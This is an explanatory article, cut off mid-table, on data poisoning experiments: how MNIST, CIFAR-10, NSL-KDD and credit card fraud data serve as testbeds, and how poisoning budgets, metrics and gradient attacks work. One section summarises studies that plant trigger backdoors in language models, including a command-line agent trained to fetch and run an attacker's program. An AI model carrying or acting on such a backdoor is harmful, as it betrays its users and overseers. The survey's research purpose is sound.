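# MNIST, CIFAR-10, NSL-KDD and the credit card fraud dataset as testbeds for data poisoning attacks and defences

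## What a poisoning experiment is and which datasets it uses

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data that a machine learning model learns from. Most research on it concerns classifiers, which are programs that assign a record (an image, an email, a card payment) to one of several classes. A training algorithm, rather than a developer, works out a classifier's rules from a training set, in which every record consists of measured values, called features, and a label naming its class. Anyone who can change the training set can therefore change the rules without editing the program. After training, the developer checks the classifier on a test set, a separate collection of labelled records not used in training.

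The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms. It also lists a few attacks outside the laboratory. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, and around the same time spammers sent millions of emails meant to disrupt the training of Gmail's spam filter. Both systems kept learning from whatever strangers sent them. Most systems are harder to poison because the attacker needs some control over the training process, so most knowledge about poisoning comes from experiments in which researchers both poison the data and train the model. Four public datasets recur in these experiments: MNIST (images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), NSL-KDD (records of simulated network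 connections, many of them attacks) and the credit card fraud dataset (real payments, a few of them fraudulent).

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, and the model later makes mistakes because of what it learned. Evasion happens after training, when the attacker alters an input so that a model nobody has tampered with gets it wrong. One of NIST's examples of evasion is a man who, according to US prosecutors, wore wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face recognition service.

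### One experiment from start to finish

Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, began a small poisoning experiment by training three simple classifiers on clean data. They used 8,000 MNIST images for training and 2,000 for testing, with the digits in their usual proportions. They scaled every pixel to a value between 0 and 1 and laid each image out as a row of 784 numbers. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine separate classes with flat boundaries, while the random forest takes a vote among 100 decision trees. Logistic regression classified 90.05% of the test images correctly, the support vector machine 84.00% and the random forest 94.75%. These accuracies are the clean baselines against which later results are compared.

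The experimenter then fixes what the attacker knows and may change. Khan and Abusager chose two attacks that use no information about the model. They set the poisoning budget, the amount of training data the attacker may alter or add, at 5%, 10% or 20%.

The label-flipping attack replaced the labels of randomly chosen training images with random wrong ones and left the images unchanged. At a budget of 20%, this produced 1,600 mislabelled images. The backdoor attack added a white square of 3 by 3 pixels to the bottom-right corner of randomly chosen images of digits other than 0 and relabelled those images "0". The attacker hopes the model will learn to treat the square as a sign of zero.

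They then trained each classifier again on each poisoned training set. Each resulting model is a victim model. They measured its accuracy on the untouched test images. For the backdoor, they also stamped the square onto test images of other digits and counted how many the model classified as zero.

With a fifth of the labels flipped, logistic regression's accuracy fell from 90.05% to 83.00% and the support vector machine's from 84.00% to 79.05%, while the random forest lost less than one percentage point. With the backdoor, the models stayed within 1.15 points of their clean baselines on ordinary test images at every poisoning budget, but they classified 98.56% to 100% of the stamped images as zero. A developer who checked only ordinary test accuracy would have noticed the flipped labels but missed the backdoor.

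The smaller numbers call for caution because each of the 2,000 test images accounts for 0.05 points. Under label flipping, the forest lost 0.55 points at a 5% budget, 0.35 at 10% and 0.75 at 20%, which is 11, 7 and 15 images. With a single random seed, the smaller loss at 10% is not evidence that more poison does less damage to the forest.

Khan and Abusager did not include a defence. A longer experiment adds one and repeats all the measurements. For example, *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) proposed a defence that looks for suspicious training records and relabels them before training. The repeated measurements must cover both the attack's success and the model's ordinary performance, because a defence that discards much of the honest data may stop the attack but ruin the model. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) reports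 both. On CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10, its defence cut the attacker's success rate from 100% to 3.67% on average across several attacks and model designs, with a negligible loss of test accuracy.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker changes

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by goal. An indiscriminate attack is meant to raise the model's error on all test data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of spam filled with words from ordinary letters, which trains a spam filter to block ordinary mail. A targeted attack is meant to make the model misclassify a chosen input or group of inputs. For example, poisoned recordings can make a speech recogniser misclassify a particular digit when a particular person says it. A backdoor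 attack makes the model misclassify any input that contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Examples of triggers are the white square above and a pair of sunglasses that makes a face recognition model misidentify anyone who wears them.

Papers use these names inconsistently. NIST and Cinà et al. also call indiscriminate attacks "availability" attacks, while other surveys call them "untargeted". Khan and Abusager describe their backdoor as a "targeted" attack because it steers images towards one class.

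Label flipping and clean-label attacks are names for what the attacker changes, whatever the goal. In label flipping the attacker changes labels and leaves features alone, for example by marking some spam as legitimate mail. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, write the operation on a label *y* from a set of classes *Y* as

$$LF(y) = \begin{cases} 1-y & \text{if } Y=\{0,1\} \\ \text{a random class from } Y \setminus \{y\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

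When a dataset has only two classes, such as fraud and no fraud, each record has only one possible wrong label, so the attacker chooses only which records to flip. Cinà and colleagues recount earlier work showing that random flips can be far less harmful than the most harmful ones, and that finding the most harmful set is computationally intractable, so attackers use approximations.

In a clean-label attack, every altered record still carries the label that a human would give it. This suits an attacker who can supply data but can't control how it is labelled. NIST's example is malware detection, where anybody can submit a file to a threat-sharing platform and antivirus software then assigns the label. Clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned data than attacks that also falsify labels. Research on targeted attacks usually uses clean labels, because an attacker who controls labels can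 succeed just by inserting a few mislabelled copies of the target. Backdoor attacks can use either false or clean labels.

How does an attacker find good poison? A fixed trigger or a random flip needs hardly any computation. The stronger methods treat the matter as an optimisation problem with two levels, which Cinà and colleagues write, in slightly simplified notation, as

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(V, \theta^{*}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^{*} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p^{\delta}, \theta)$$

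Here *D* is the clean training data, *D*ₚ the poison records, δ the changes the attacker makes to those records, and Δ the range of changes open to the attacker. The right-hand part is the victim's ordinary training, which finds the model parameters θ\* that best fit the mixed data. The left-hand part is the attacker's search for the changes that maximise the trained model's error *L* on clean validation records *V*. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead looks for the changes that bring the chosen input closest to the wrong class. Every adjustment of the poison changes the outcome of training, so an exact solution would require retraining the model at each step. Goldblum and colleagues explain that, for neural networks, attackers approximate the solution by simulating a few steps of training or using some other shortcut.

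### What the attacker knows

Researchers classify attackers as white-box, grey-box or black-box according to how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, the type of model and its settings. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption is useful for testing defences against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, though some can send inputs to the trained model and observe its outputs. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls between these two extremes.

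Sources define "grey-box" differently. For NIST, a grey-box attacker might know the model's architecture but not its parameters, or the whole model but not the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the grey-box attacker knows the features, the model and the training data, but not the defence. Sources also disagree on how to classify a common technique in which the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, makes poison that works against it, and relies on the poison also working against the victim's model. Cinà and colleagues count this as black-box, while admitting that it presumes partial knowledge, and NIST discusses it under grey-box. The label alone therefore gives a reader little information, so a careful paper lists each thing the attacker knows.

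When describing what the attacker knows, it is easy to forget the test data and the defence. Cinà and colleagues found that some attacks work only if the attacker knows in advance exactly which input the model is to misclassify, so an attack that succeeds on one photograph of a dog may fail on another. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it faces is called an adaptive attack, and NIST includes it in its definition of white-box.

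How the victim trains the model also matters. In training from scratch, the model learns everything from the poisoned dataset. In fine-tuning, the victim takes a model that someone else has trained and adjusts it, often only its last layer, on a smaller dataset that may contain the poison. Cinà and colleagues add a case in which the victim outsources all the training to a company that is itself the attacker and can alter much more than the data.

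### The measures

The basic measures start from four counts. Take a fraud detector and call fraud the positive class. True positives (*TP*) are frauds that the model flags, false positives (*FP*) are honest payments that it flags, true negatives (*TN*) are honest payments that it lets through, and false negatives (*FN*) are frauds that it lets through. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

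$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of frauds that the model catches, and F1 is high only when both are high. With more than two classes, one can compute these three measures for each class, treating all other classes as negative, and average the results. Khan and Abusager used this "macro" version. Clean accuracy is the poisoned model's accuracy on unaltered test data.

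Most classifiers produce a score, and the user picks a threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more fraud and raises more false alarms. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) sums up performance over all thresholds. A common way to calculate it is

$$\text{AUPRC} = \sum_{n} (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

where *P*ₙ and *R*ₙ are precision and recall at the *n*-th threshold, going from the strictest to the loosest, and *R*₀ is zero. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking scores about the share of positives in the data, which for the credit card payments is 0.0017. Accuracy behaves very differently on the same file: a model that declares every payment honest is right 99.83% of the time and catches no fraud at all. The dataset's description, in a copy on the data site Baselight, warns users that accuracy is not meaningful for data so unbalanced.

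Attack success rate measures the attacker's side of the result. For a backdoor with target class *t*, write *x*⁺ for a test input *x* with the trigger added, *y* for its true class, and *M* for the victim model. Then

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ with } y \neq t \text{ and } M(x^{+}) = t}{\text{number of } x \text{ with } y \neq t}$$

The count excludes inputs that already belong to class *t*, because a trigger with no effect would otherwise score around 10% on a test set with ten equal classes. For a targeted attack, the success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. Each attempt normally requires training a new victim model, so a precise estimate takes a lot of computation.

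Defences that detect poisoned records are scored with the same terms as the victim model. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) defines a true positive as a poisoned record that the defence flags, and a false positive as a legitimate training record that it flags. In a paper on fraud or network intrusion, "recall" may therefore describe how well the victim model detects fraud or intrusions, or how well the defence detects poison, so readers have to check which is meant.

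### The four datasets

LeCun, Cortes and Burges assembled MNIST from handwriting that NIST had collected from Census Bureau employees and high-school students (*THE MNIST DATABASE*). Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton created CIFAR-10 by labelling a selection from a much larger collection of tiny images (*The CIFAR-10 dataset*). According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, it was meant for evaluating models that generate images and became a classification benchmark later. Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues published NSL-KDD, a reduced version of an older intrusion detection dataset, in 2009 (*A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*). The NSL-KDD class counts below come from *A hybrid machine learning method for increasing the performance of network intrusion detection*. The payments company Worldline and the Université Libre de Bruxelles (ULB) collected the credit card data. According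 to the copy of their description on OpenML, confidentiality kept them from releasing the original features, and 28 of the 30 columns hold mathematical combinations of the originals (principal components). The copy titled *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) is a single file with no division into training and test data.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | NSL-KDD | Credit card data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin and year | LeCun, Cortes and Burges, from NIST handwriting; 1998 | University of Toronto; 2009 | University of New Brunswick, from simulated traffic of 1998; 2009 | Worldline and ULB; European payments over two days in September 2013 |
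| Records | 70,000 images | 60,000 images | 148,517 connections | 284,807 payments |
| Features | 784 (28 × 28 grey pixels) | 3,072 (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) | 41 | 30 (28 components, time, amount) |
| Classes | 10 digits | 10 kinds of object | Normal and four groups of attack, often merged into two classes | Honest and fraudulent |
| Class balance | Roughly even | Exactly even, 6,000 each | In training: 67,343 normal; attack groups of 45,927, 11,656, 995 and 52 | 492 frauds (0.17%) |
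| Official split | 60,000 training, 10,000 test | 50,000 training, 10,000 test | 125,973 training, 22,544 test | None |

Researchers adopted these four datasets largely because they are free, small enough to fit on an ordinary computer, and familiar enough that most readers of a paper already know what a good score looks like. NSL-KDD and the credit card data also come from security work, where attackers have an obvious motive to corrupt a detector.

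NSL-KDD is free, but the University of New Brunswick, which maintains it, has posted a notice that the dataset "is not available at this time". The dataset's terms let anyone republish it with a citation, and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, points users to an unofficial copy on GitHub.

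## Setting the attacker's budget and choosing the measure of harm

Papers usually state the poisoning budget as a percentage of the training set. Poisoning 1% of the training set is a different attack on each of the four datasets, because they differ in size and, more importantly, in class balance.

### One percent on four datasets

A 1% budget covers 600 of the 60,000 images in the official MNIST training set and 500 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's. If the attacker picks images at random, that is about 60 per digit on MNIST and about 50 per class on CIFAR-10.

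On NSL-KDD, a 1% budget lets an attacker alter about 1,260 of the 125,973 training records. That is enough to relabel every record in the two smallest of the four attack groups as normal traffic, with more than 200 changes left over. These groups are remote-to-local attacks (995 records), in which an outsider gains access to a machine over the network, and user-to-root attacks (52 records), in which an ordinary user obtains administrator's rights.

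The credit card data have no official split, so a budget stated as a percentage of the training set has no fixed size until the experimenter divides the data. *Foe for Fraud* (2025), a study of evasion attacks, put 80% of the payments into the training set by stratified sampling, which keeps the share of fraud the same in both parts. That training set has 227,845 payments, about 394 of them fraudulent. A 1% budget would cover about 2,278 labels, nearly six times the number of fraudulent payments.

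Suppose the attacker flips those 2,278 labels at random. Only about 4 of the flips fall on frauds, and the other 2,274 turn honest payments into supposed frauds. The training set now contains 390 correctly labelled frauds and 2,274 false ones, so about 85% of the records labelled "fraud" are wrong. In general, if π is the true share of fraud and the attacker flips a random share ε of all labels, the wrong share of the fraud labels is

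$$w = \frac{\varepsilon(1-\pi)}{\varepsilon(1-\pi) + (1-\varepsilon)\pi}$$

*w* equals ε when the two classes are the same size, but it rises very fast when fraud is rare. It reaches one half when ε equals π, which in the credit card dataset means flipping 0.17% of the labels.

The same thing happens on NSL-KDD if the experimenter keeps all five classes. When 1,260 random records each get a random wrong label, about 315 of them are labelled "user-to-root", a class with 52 real records. If the experimenter merges the four attack groups into a single class, only about 1% of the "attack" labels are wrong.

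| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | NSL-KDD (five classes) | Credit card data (80% for training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | 60,000 | 50,000 | 125,973 | 227,845 |
| 1% budget | 600 | 500 | 1,260 | 2,278 |
| Smallest class | Roughly 6,000 | 5,000 | 52 | 394 |
| Wrong labels in that class after 1% random flips | About 1% | About 1% | About 86% | About 85% |
| Budget that relabels the whole class | About 10% | 10% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

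A model may still learn to detect fraud when 85% of the fraud labels are wrong. The false frauds are scattered among some 227,000 honest payments, so a model that averages over similar records would give a typical honest payment a fraud probability of only about 1%. The danger grows if the victim rebalances the classes, as people who work with this dataset often do. With equal total weight on the two labels, the same averaging gives a typical honest payment a fraud probability of about 46%, just under the usual threshold of 50%. *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (Hayat and Magnier, 2025) describes another rebalancing method, SMOTE, as generating synthetic records between neighbouring members of the rare class. Here, SMOTE would build most of its new "frauds" from honest payments. SMOTE also enlarges the training set, so the attacker's budget should refer to the records before rebalancing.

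### Random, class-targeted and added-record budgets

An attacker who can choose which labels to flip needs to flip far fewer. Relabelling only the 394 frauds as legitimate changes 0.17% of the labels and leaves the victim model with no examples of fraud to learn from. The 1% random attack flips almost six times as many labels, yet 99% of the real frauds stay correctly labelled. Random flips also encourage false alarms, while the class-targeted attack makes the model miss fraud. On MNIST or CIFAR-10, erasing one class would take about 10% of the labels.

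A backdoor budget can also be measured as a share of the class that receives the poison. In Khan and Abusager's MNIST experiment, the 20% budget added 1,600 images stamped with a white square to class 0, which had only about 800 genuine zeros. Two thirds of the images labelled "0" therefore carried the square. Even with the smallest budget, 5%, stamped images made up a third of the class. These shares make the backdoor's near-perfect success less surprising.

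Some attackers can only add records. If they add *m* records to *N* honest ones, the poisoned share of the training set is *m*/(*N* + *m*), which is smaller than *m*/*N*. The difference is trivial when *m*/*N* is 1% but not when it is 20%. Adding 12,000 images to MNIST's 60,000 makes the training set 16.7% poison, and reaching 20% would take 15,000. These attackers also can't remove honest records, so adding 394 copies of the frauds with the label "honest" contradicts the real examples but leaves them in the training set.

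A third way is to set the budget relative to the size of the group under attack. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who wants the model to fail on one natural subgroup of the data, such as a cluster of similar images, and to behave normally elsewhere. If the subgroup has *m* members, the attacker adds α*m* mislabelled records, with α between 0.5 and 2 in their experiments. On CIFAR-10, 126 added records produced a 74% error rate on one subgroup. Half of the official training images were reserved for the attacker's use, so the victim trained on the other 25,000, and the 126 records equal about 0.5% of that number. This is a small share of the whole dataset, but the added records are all concentrated in one small region of it.

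### How accuracy can hide the harm

Accuracy is an average over classes, weighted by their size in the test set. Write *s*ₖ for the share of test records that belong to class *k*, and *r*ₖ for the recall on that class. Then accuracy is the sum of *s*ₖ*r*ₖ over all classes. If an attack lowers the recall on class *c* from *r*ₖ to *r*ₖ′ (with *k* = *c*) and leaves the other classes alone, the accuracy lost is

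$$A - A' = s_c\,(r_c - r_c') \;\le\; s_c\, r_c \;\le\; s_c$$

Misclassifying every example of a class lowers accuracy by at most that class's share of the test set. An 80/20 split of the credit card dataset puts about 98 frauds among the 56,962 test payments. A model that misses all of them loses at most 0.17 percentage points of accuracy, which is less than the variation between random seeds in many experiments. On MNIST or CIFAR-10, the same failure can lower accuracy by up to about 10 points, which is easy to notice.

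*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) states this bound and illustrates it with sound recordings. The data were about 9,600 clips of single vehicles at Melbourne junctions, 84.4% of them cars and 2.7% trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars and trained a small neural network on the altered data. Over three random seeds, the network classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while overall accuracy was 87.6% both before and after the attack.

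Dahme describes the budget as 0.5%, or 48 of all 9,600 clips, including the test clips. The training set had only about 182 trucks, so the attack changed roughly 26% of the class it targeted. Overall accuracy did not change, although misclassifying nearly all the trucks should have lowered it by up to 2.6 points. Either the clean network already misclassified most trucks or the poisoned one improved on other vehicles, but one can't tell which because Dahme gives no recall for trucks before the attack. A network that labelled every clip a car would have scored 84.4%, so little of the 87.6% depended on the rarer vehicles.

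Dahme also defines the bound by the class's share of the training data, but the derivation above requires its share of the test data, and the two differ widely on NSL-KDD. Divekar, Parekh and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking datasets for Anomaly-based Network Intrusion Detection*, count 2,754 remote-to-local records in the test set, or 12.2%, against 0.79% in training. User-to-root attacks make up 0.89% of the test set (200 records) and 0.04% of the training set. An experimenter who used the training shares would expect losing all remote-to-local detection to lower accuracy by less than one point, when it could lower it by twelve.

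It could also cause no loss, because the tighter form of the bound, *s*ₖ*r*ₖ, depends on how well the clean model did. Divekar and colleagues trained six common classifiers on unpoisoned NSL-KDD and scored them by F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. On remote-to-local attacks, the random forest scored 0, the decision tree and the neural network scored 3, and the support vector machine did best with 31. On user-to-root attacks, no classifier scored above 12. An attacker can do little damage to detection that barely works, so a paper that reports poor recall on these groups after poisoning shows little unless it also gives the clean recall.

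The bound covers missed records of one class, so false alarms need a separate check. If the poisoned fraud detector flags 1% of honest test payments, its accuracy falls by only one point, but it raises about 569 false alarms. Even if it catches all 98 frauds, its precision is below 15%. Hayat and Magnier's review of fraud detection papers includes an unpoisoned model with a reported accuracy of 97.2% but a precision of 36.8% and a recall of 39.2%.

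### Counts and percentages

The strongest evidence against setting the budget as a percentage comes from language models, whose training sets are large enough for the choice to matter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Into each training set they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

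The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the text, or about 155,000 documents of the same length for the largest model.

In these runs the model grew along with the data, and a larger model may learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained their two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, with similar results. In a fine-tuning experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, they changed only the size of the dataset. The backdoor made the model answer in German, and it needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09%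 of the largest.

This means that a percentage threshold such as "the attack works from 5%" may reflect the size of the training set more than the attack itself. Khan and Abusager's 5% was 400 of 8,000 images. The same 400 images would be 0.67% of the full MNIST training set, yet the backdoor should still work if its success depends on the number of poisoned images rather than their share. For images, this can only be settled by running the attack at both sizes. The section on CIFAR-10 describes an experiment on training-set size.

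However, the number of poisoned examples an attack needs can depend on the training settings. Souly and colleagues found that the number needed to pass 80% success in the German experiment rose from 20 to 90 when they lowered the learning rate, the size of each training step, by a factor of 16. Harder goals may also need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model that operates a computer's command line download and run an attacker's program whenever a rare string appeared. They put 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number above, into a training set of 100 billion tokens. After the usual further training on clean data, the model obeyed the trigger on only 1.4% of test prompts, even though one success in 32 tries was enough for a prompt to count. At 200 times that budget, the figure was 20%. The low-budget result comes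 from a single training run, and the clean training may explain part of the gap between the two studies, since Souly and colleagues measured their pretraining backdoor without such a stage.

Theory gives a reason to keep percentages for some purposes. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if the most efficient learning method needs *n* clean examples to get a given test input right, no defence can withstand more than about *N*/*n* poisoned records in a training set of size *N*, up to a constant factor. At that level, a random sample of *n* records would contain at least one poisoned record on average, so the learner could not count on getting enough clean examples. They proved the relation for several simplified classification tasks, but not in general. Under the conjecture, the tolerable amount of poison grows in proportion to the dataset.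 This can be consistent with the constant 250, because Wang and colleagues describe the best possible defence, while Souly and colleagues trained models with no defence against poisoning. Ordinary training may fail at a small fixed count even if a good defence could, in principle, withstand poisoning up to a fixed percentage.

For indiscriminate attacks the percentage is the more natural unit, because the model fits a mixture of clean and poisoned data and the proportions of the mixture decide where it ends up. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared language models trained on partly corrupted text with clean models of the same design and training length. The relative loss of quality on clean text, Δ, followed an approximate power law in the poison rate ε:

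$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

They also proved that *a* should in general be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with ε around a well-defined clean optimum. A small amount of poison shifts the parameters in proportion to ε, and near the optimum the error grows with the square of that shift, so doubling the poison would quadruple the damage. But the exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and both *C* and *a* changed with model size and length of training. A damage curve measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to the damage on another, even at the same percentage of poison.

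### What to report

A paper makes the budget clear when it gives the number of poisoned records, their share of the training set and of each class they leave or enter, and whether the attacker replaced records or added them. For the class-targeted attack on the credit card data, a paper would report 394 flipped labels, or 0.17% of the 227,845 training payments, covering all of the frauds and none of the honest payments.

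The right measure of harm depends on what the attacker wants. Accuracy is adequate for an indiscriminate attack on balanced data. In Khan and Abusager's label-flipping runs on MNIST, the drops in accuracy and macro-averaged F1 never differed by more than 0.11 points. On NSL-KDD, the macro average or the recall on each class is safer, though Divekar and colleagues found that most of the intrusion detection papers they read relied mainly on accuracy. For fraud, Hayat and Magnier recommend the precision-recall curve over the more common ROC curve. The ROC curve plots recall against the share of honest payments flagged, and it can look too favourable when fraud is rare.

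For attacks on a class or subgroup, Jagielski and colleagues use two measures that work on all four datasets. Target damage is the rise in error on the attacked group, and collateral damage is the rise in error on everything else. Both are relative to a clean model and use test records that the attacker has not seen. When the target is a single image, a successful attack changes accuracy on the 10,000 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10 by only 0.01 percentage points, so the attack success rate is the useful measure.

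Evaluating a backdoor requires its attack success rate, the model's clean accuracy and, as a control, the rate at which the same inputs are assigned to the attacker's class without the trigger. Dahme's second experiment shows why the control is needed. It added a bright square to the sound images of the relabelled trucks, and the network then classified 94.87% of test trucks as cars both with and without the square. The false labels had therefore caused the misclassifications, and the square had contributed nothing.

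## Testing attacks on digit images: MNIST

Several attacks that later poisoning research builds on were first tested on MNIST. Its images are small and even simple models classify them well, so researchers can calculate effective poisoned examples almost exactly and repeat experiments many times.

### Where the digits come from

NIST's handwriting collection had a training set written by 2,000 Census Bureau employees and a harder test set written by 500 high-school students. LeCun, Cortes and Burges wanted training and test data of the same kind, so they built MNIST by mixing writers from both groups into each set. They shrank every digit to fit a 20×20-pixel box and centred it in a 28×28 frame. Nobody kept a full record of the procedure, but in *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed it closely enough to trace each MNIST digit to its source. They also reconstructed 50,000 test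 images that MNIST's creators had prepared but never distributed. A small neural network misclassified 0.82% of the official test images and 1.08% of these.

Their work also shows why an experimenter who wants only part of MNIST should pick images at random rather than take the first thousand from the training or test file. In a run of consecutive training images, about half are likely to come from a single writer. The first 5,001 test images come from students, while the rest come from only 48 Census employees, whose digits are much cleaner.

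Poisoning researchers often cut MNIST down to two digits, such as 1 and 7. A basic support vector machine separates only two classes, and the early gradient attacks worked only on two-class models. Many attacks also build their poison one record at a time, so a smaller training set saves time. The 1 and 7 pair has 13,007 training images, so poisoning 3% takes about 390 images, compared with 1,800 for the full training set. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang used the same pair to test a certified defence in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017).

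### The attack as a two-level problem

The early attacks on MNIST try to solve the two-level problem from the first section, in which the attacker looks for the poison that does most harm to the model the victim then trains. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, put two limits on the attacker:

$$S_p \subseteq C, \quad |S_p| \le \varepsilon\,|S_c|$$

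*S*ₚ is the set of poison records, *S*c is the clean training set, and ε is the budget as a share of the clean set. *C* is the permitted region, which contains all the records the attacker could submit. For MNIST, *C* contains every image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

Counting errors on the validation records gives the attacker little guidance, because a slight change to a poison image usually changes no classification at all. Attackers therefore maximise a loss that changes gradually. For a support vector machine with weights *w* and offset *b*, and labels *y* of +1 or −1, this is the hinge loss:

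$$\ell = \max\{0,\; 1 - y\,(w \cdot x + b)\}$$

The loss is zero for a record well within the correct side of the boundary and grows without limit as a record moves further onto the wrong side. A poison record far on the wrong side therefore strongly influences where training places the boundary.

### The gradient attack of 2012

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) solved this problem for one poison image at a time. The procedure for the pair 7 and 1 is as follows.

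1. Train the support vector machine on the clean images.
2. Copy a random 7 and label the copy "1".
3. Add the copy to the training set and update the trained model.
4. Calculate how the hinge loss on the validation images would respond to a small change in each of the copy's 784 pixels. These 784 numbers are the gradient.
5. Move the pixels a small, fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
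6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the loss almost stops rising.

Step 4 is the difficult one because changing the image also changes the trained model. The boundary of a support vector machine depends only on its support vectors, which are the training records close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it. As long as a small change to the poison image leaves each record in its current role, the best boundary shifts smoothly, and solving a set of linear equations gives the shift. Larger steps could change the roles and make the calculation wrong, so the attack takes many tiny steps.

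Biggio and colleagues tried the digit pairs 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. They trained on 100 random images, used 500 for validation and tested on all the official test images of the two digits. In their example runs, a single poison image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The same image did much less damage when it was mislabelled but its pixels had not yet been altered. The alterations visibly straighten the lower stroke of the 7 until it resembles a 1.

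One image in 101 is only 1% of the training set, but these results depend on that set being tiny. With 784 weights and 100 images, a flat boundary can fit almost any labelling, so a single image can move it a long way. When Biggio and colleagues averaged over many random samples and added more poisoned images, the error rose steadily but varied widely, which they attributed to the small samples. They also assumed that the attacker controls the labels, which would not hold if the victim had people check them.

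### Extending the attack to neural networks

For a model with parameters *w*, the gradient in step 4 has a general form:

$$\nabla_x L = -\,(\nabla_x \nabla_w \mathcal{L})\,(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L})^{-1}\,\nabla_w L$$

*L* is the loss on the validation records, and 𝓛 is the loss that training minimises. From right to left, the three factors measure how the validation loss depends on the parameters, how far the parameters move when the gradient of the training loss changes, and how a change to the poison record *x* alters that gradient. The middle factor requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which would have about 200 billion entries for a network with 450,000 parameters. The formula also assumes that training has reached an exact optimum, but developers usually stop training a neural network before that.

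Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, avoided both problems. They trained the model for a fixed number of steps, 60 in their main MNIST tests, and then retraced those steps from last to first, adding up how much the poison record had influenced the final parameters. Storing the parameters from every step would take too much memory, so they recovered the earlier ones by undoing each update. The method needs only matrix-vector products, which a computer can calculate without writing out the large matrix.

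The first attack was on logistic regression trained on all ten digits, with 1,000 training images and ten random splits of the data. With fewer than 6% poison images, the error almost doubled, a much larger increase than random label flips caused. A targeted version was designed to make the model classify 8s as 3s. With fewer than 4% poison images, the error on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, while the error on 3s rose only slightly.

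The attack was much less successful on a convolutional neural network, a type that scans an image with small filters. The network had to distinguish only the digits 1, 5 and 6. Ten poison images among 1,000 hardly changed its error, but raised logistic regression's error from 2% to 4.3% in the same setting. Poison made for logistic regression had no effect on the network. Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that deep networks may be more resilient, at least to very small amounts of poison.

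### From a thousand images to the full dataset

In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) tested whether such results hold on larger training sets. They kept the poisoning budget at 3% and varied the number of training images of 1s and 7s. Both the 2012 attack and the back-gradient attack became weaker as the training set grew. The percentage of poisoned data is therefore a poor guide to how well these attacks work, even though it is the natural unit for an indiscriminate budget.

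They then used all ten digits of the full dataset, with 42,000 images for training and 18,000 for validation. Their own attack uses a second neural network, trained to turn clean digits into poison in large batches without changing the labels. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the victim model lost under each attack and how long the poison took to make.

| | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
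|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 92.35% | 98.04% | 99.13% |
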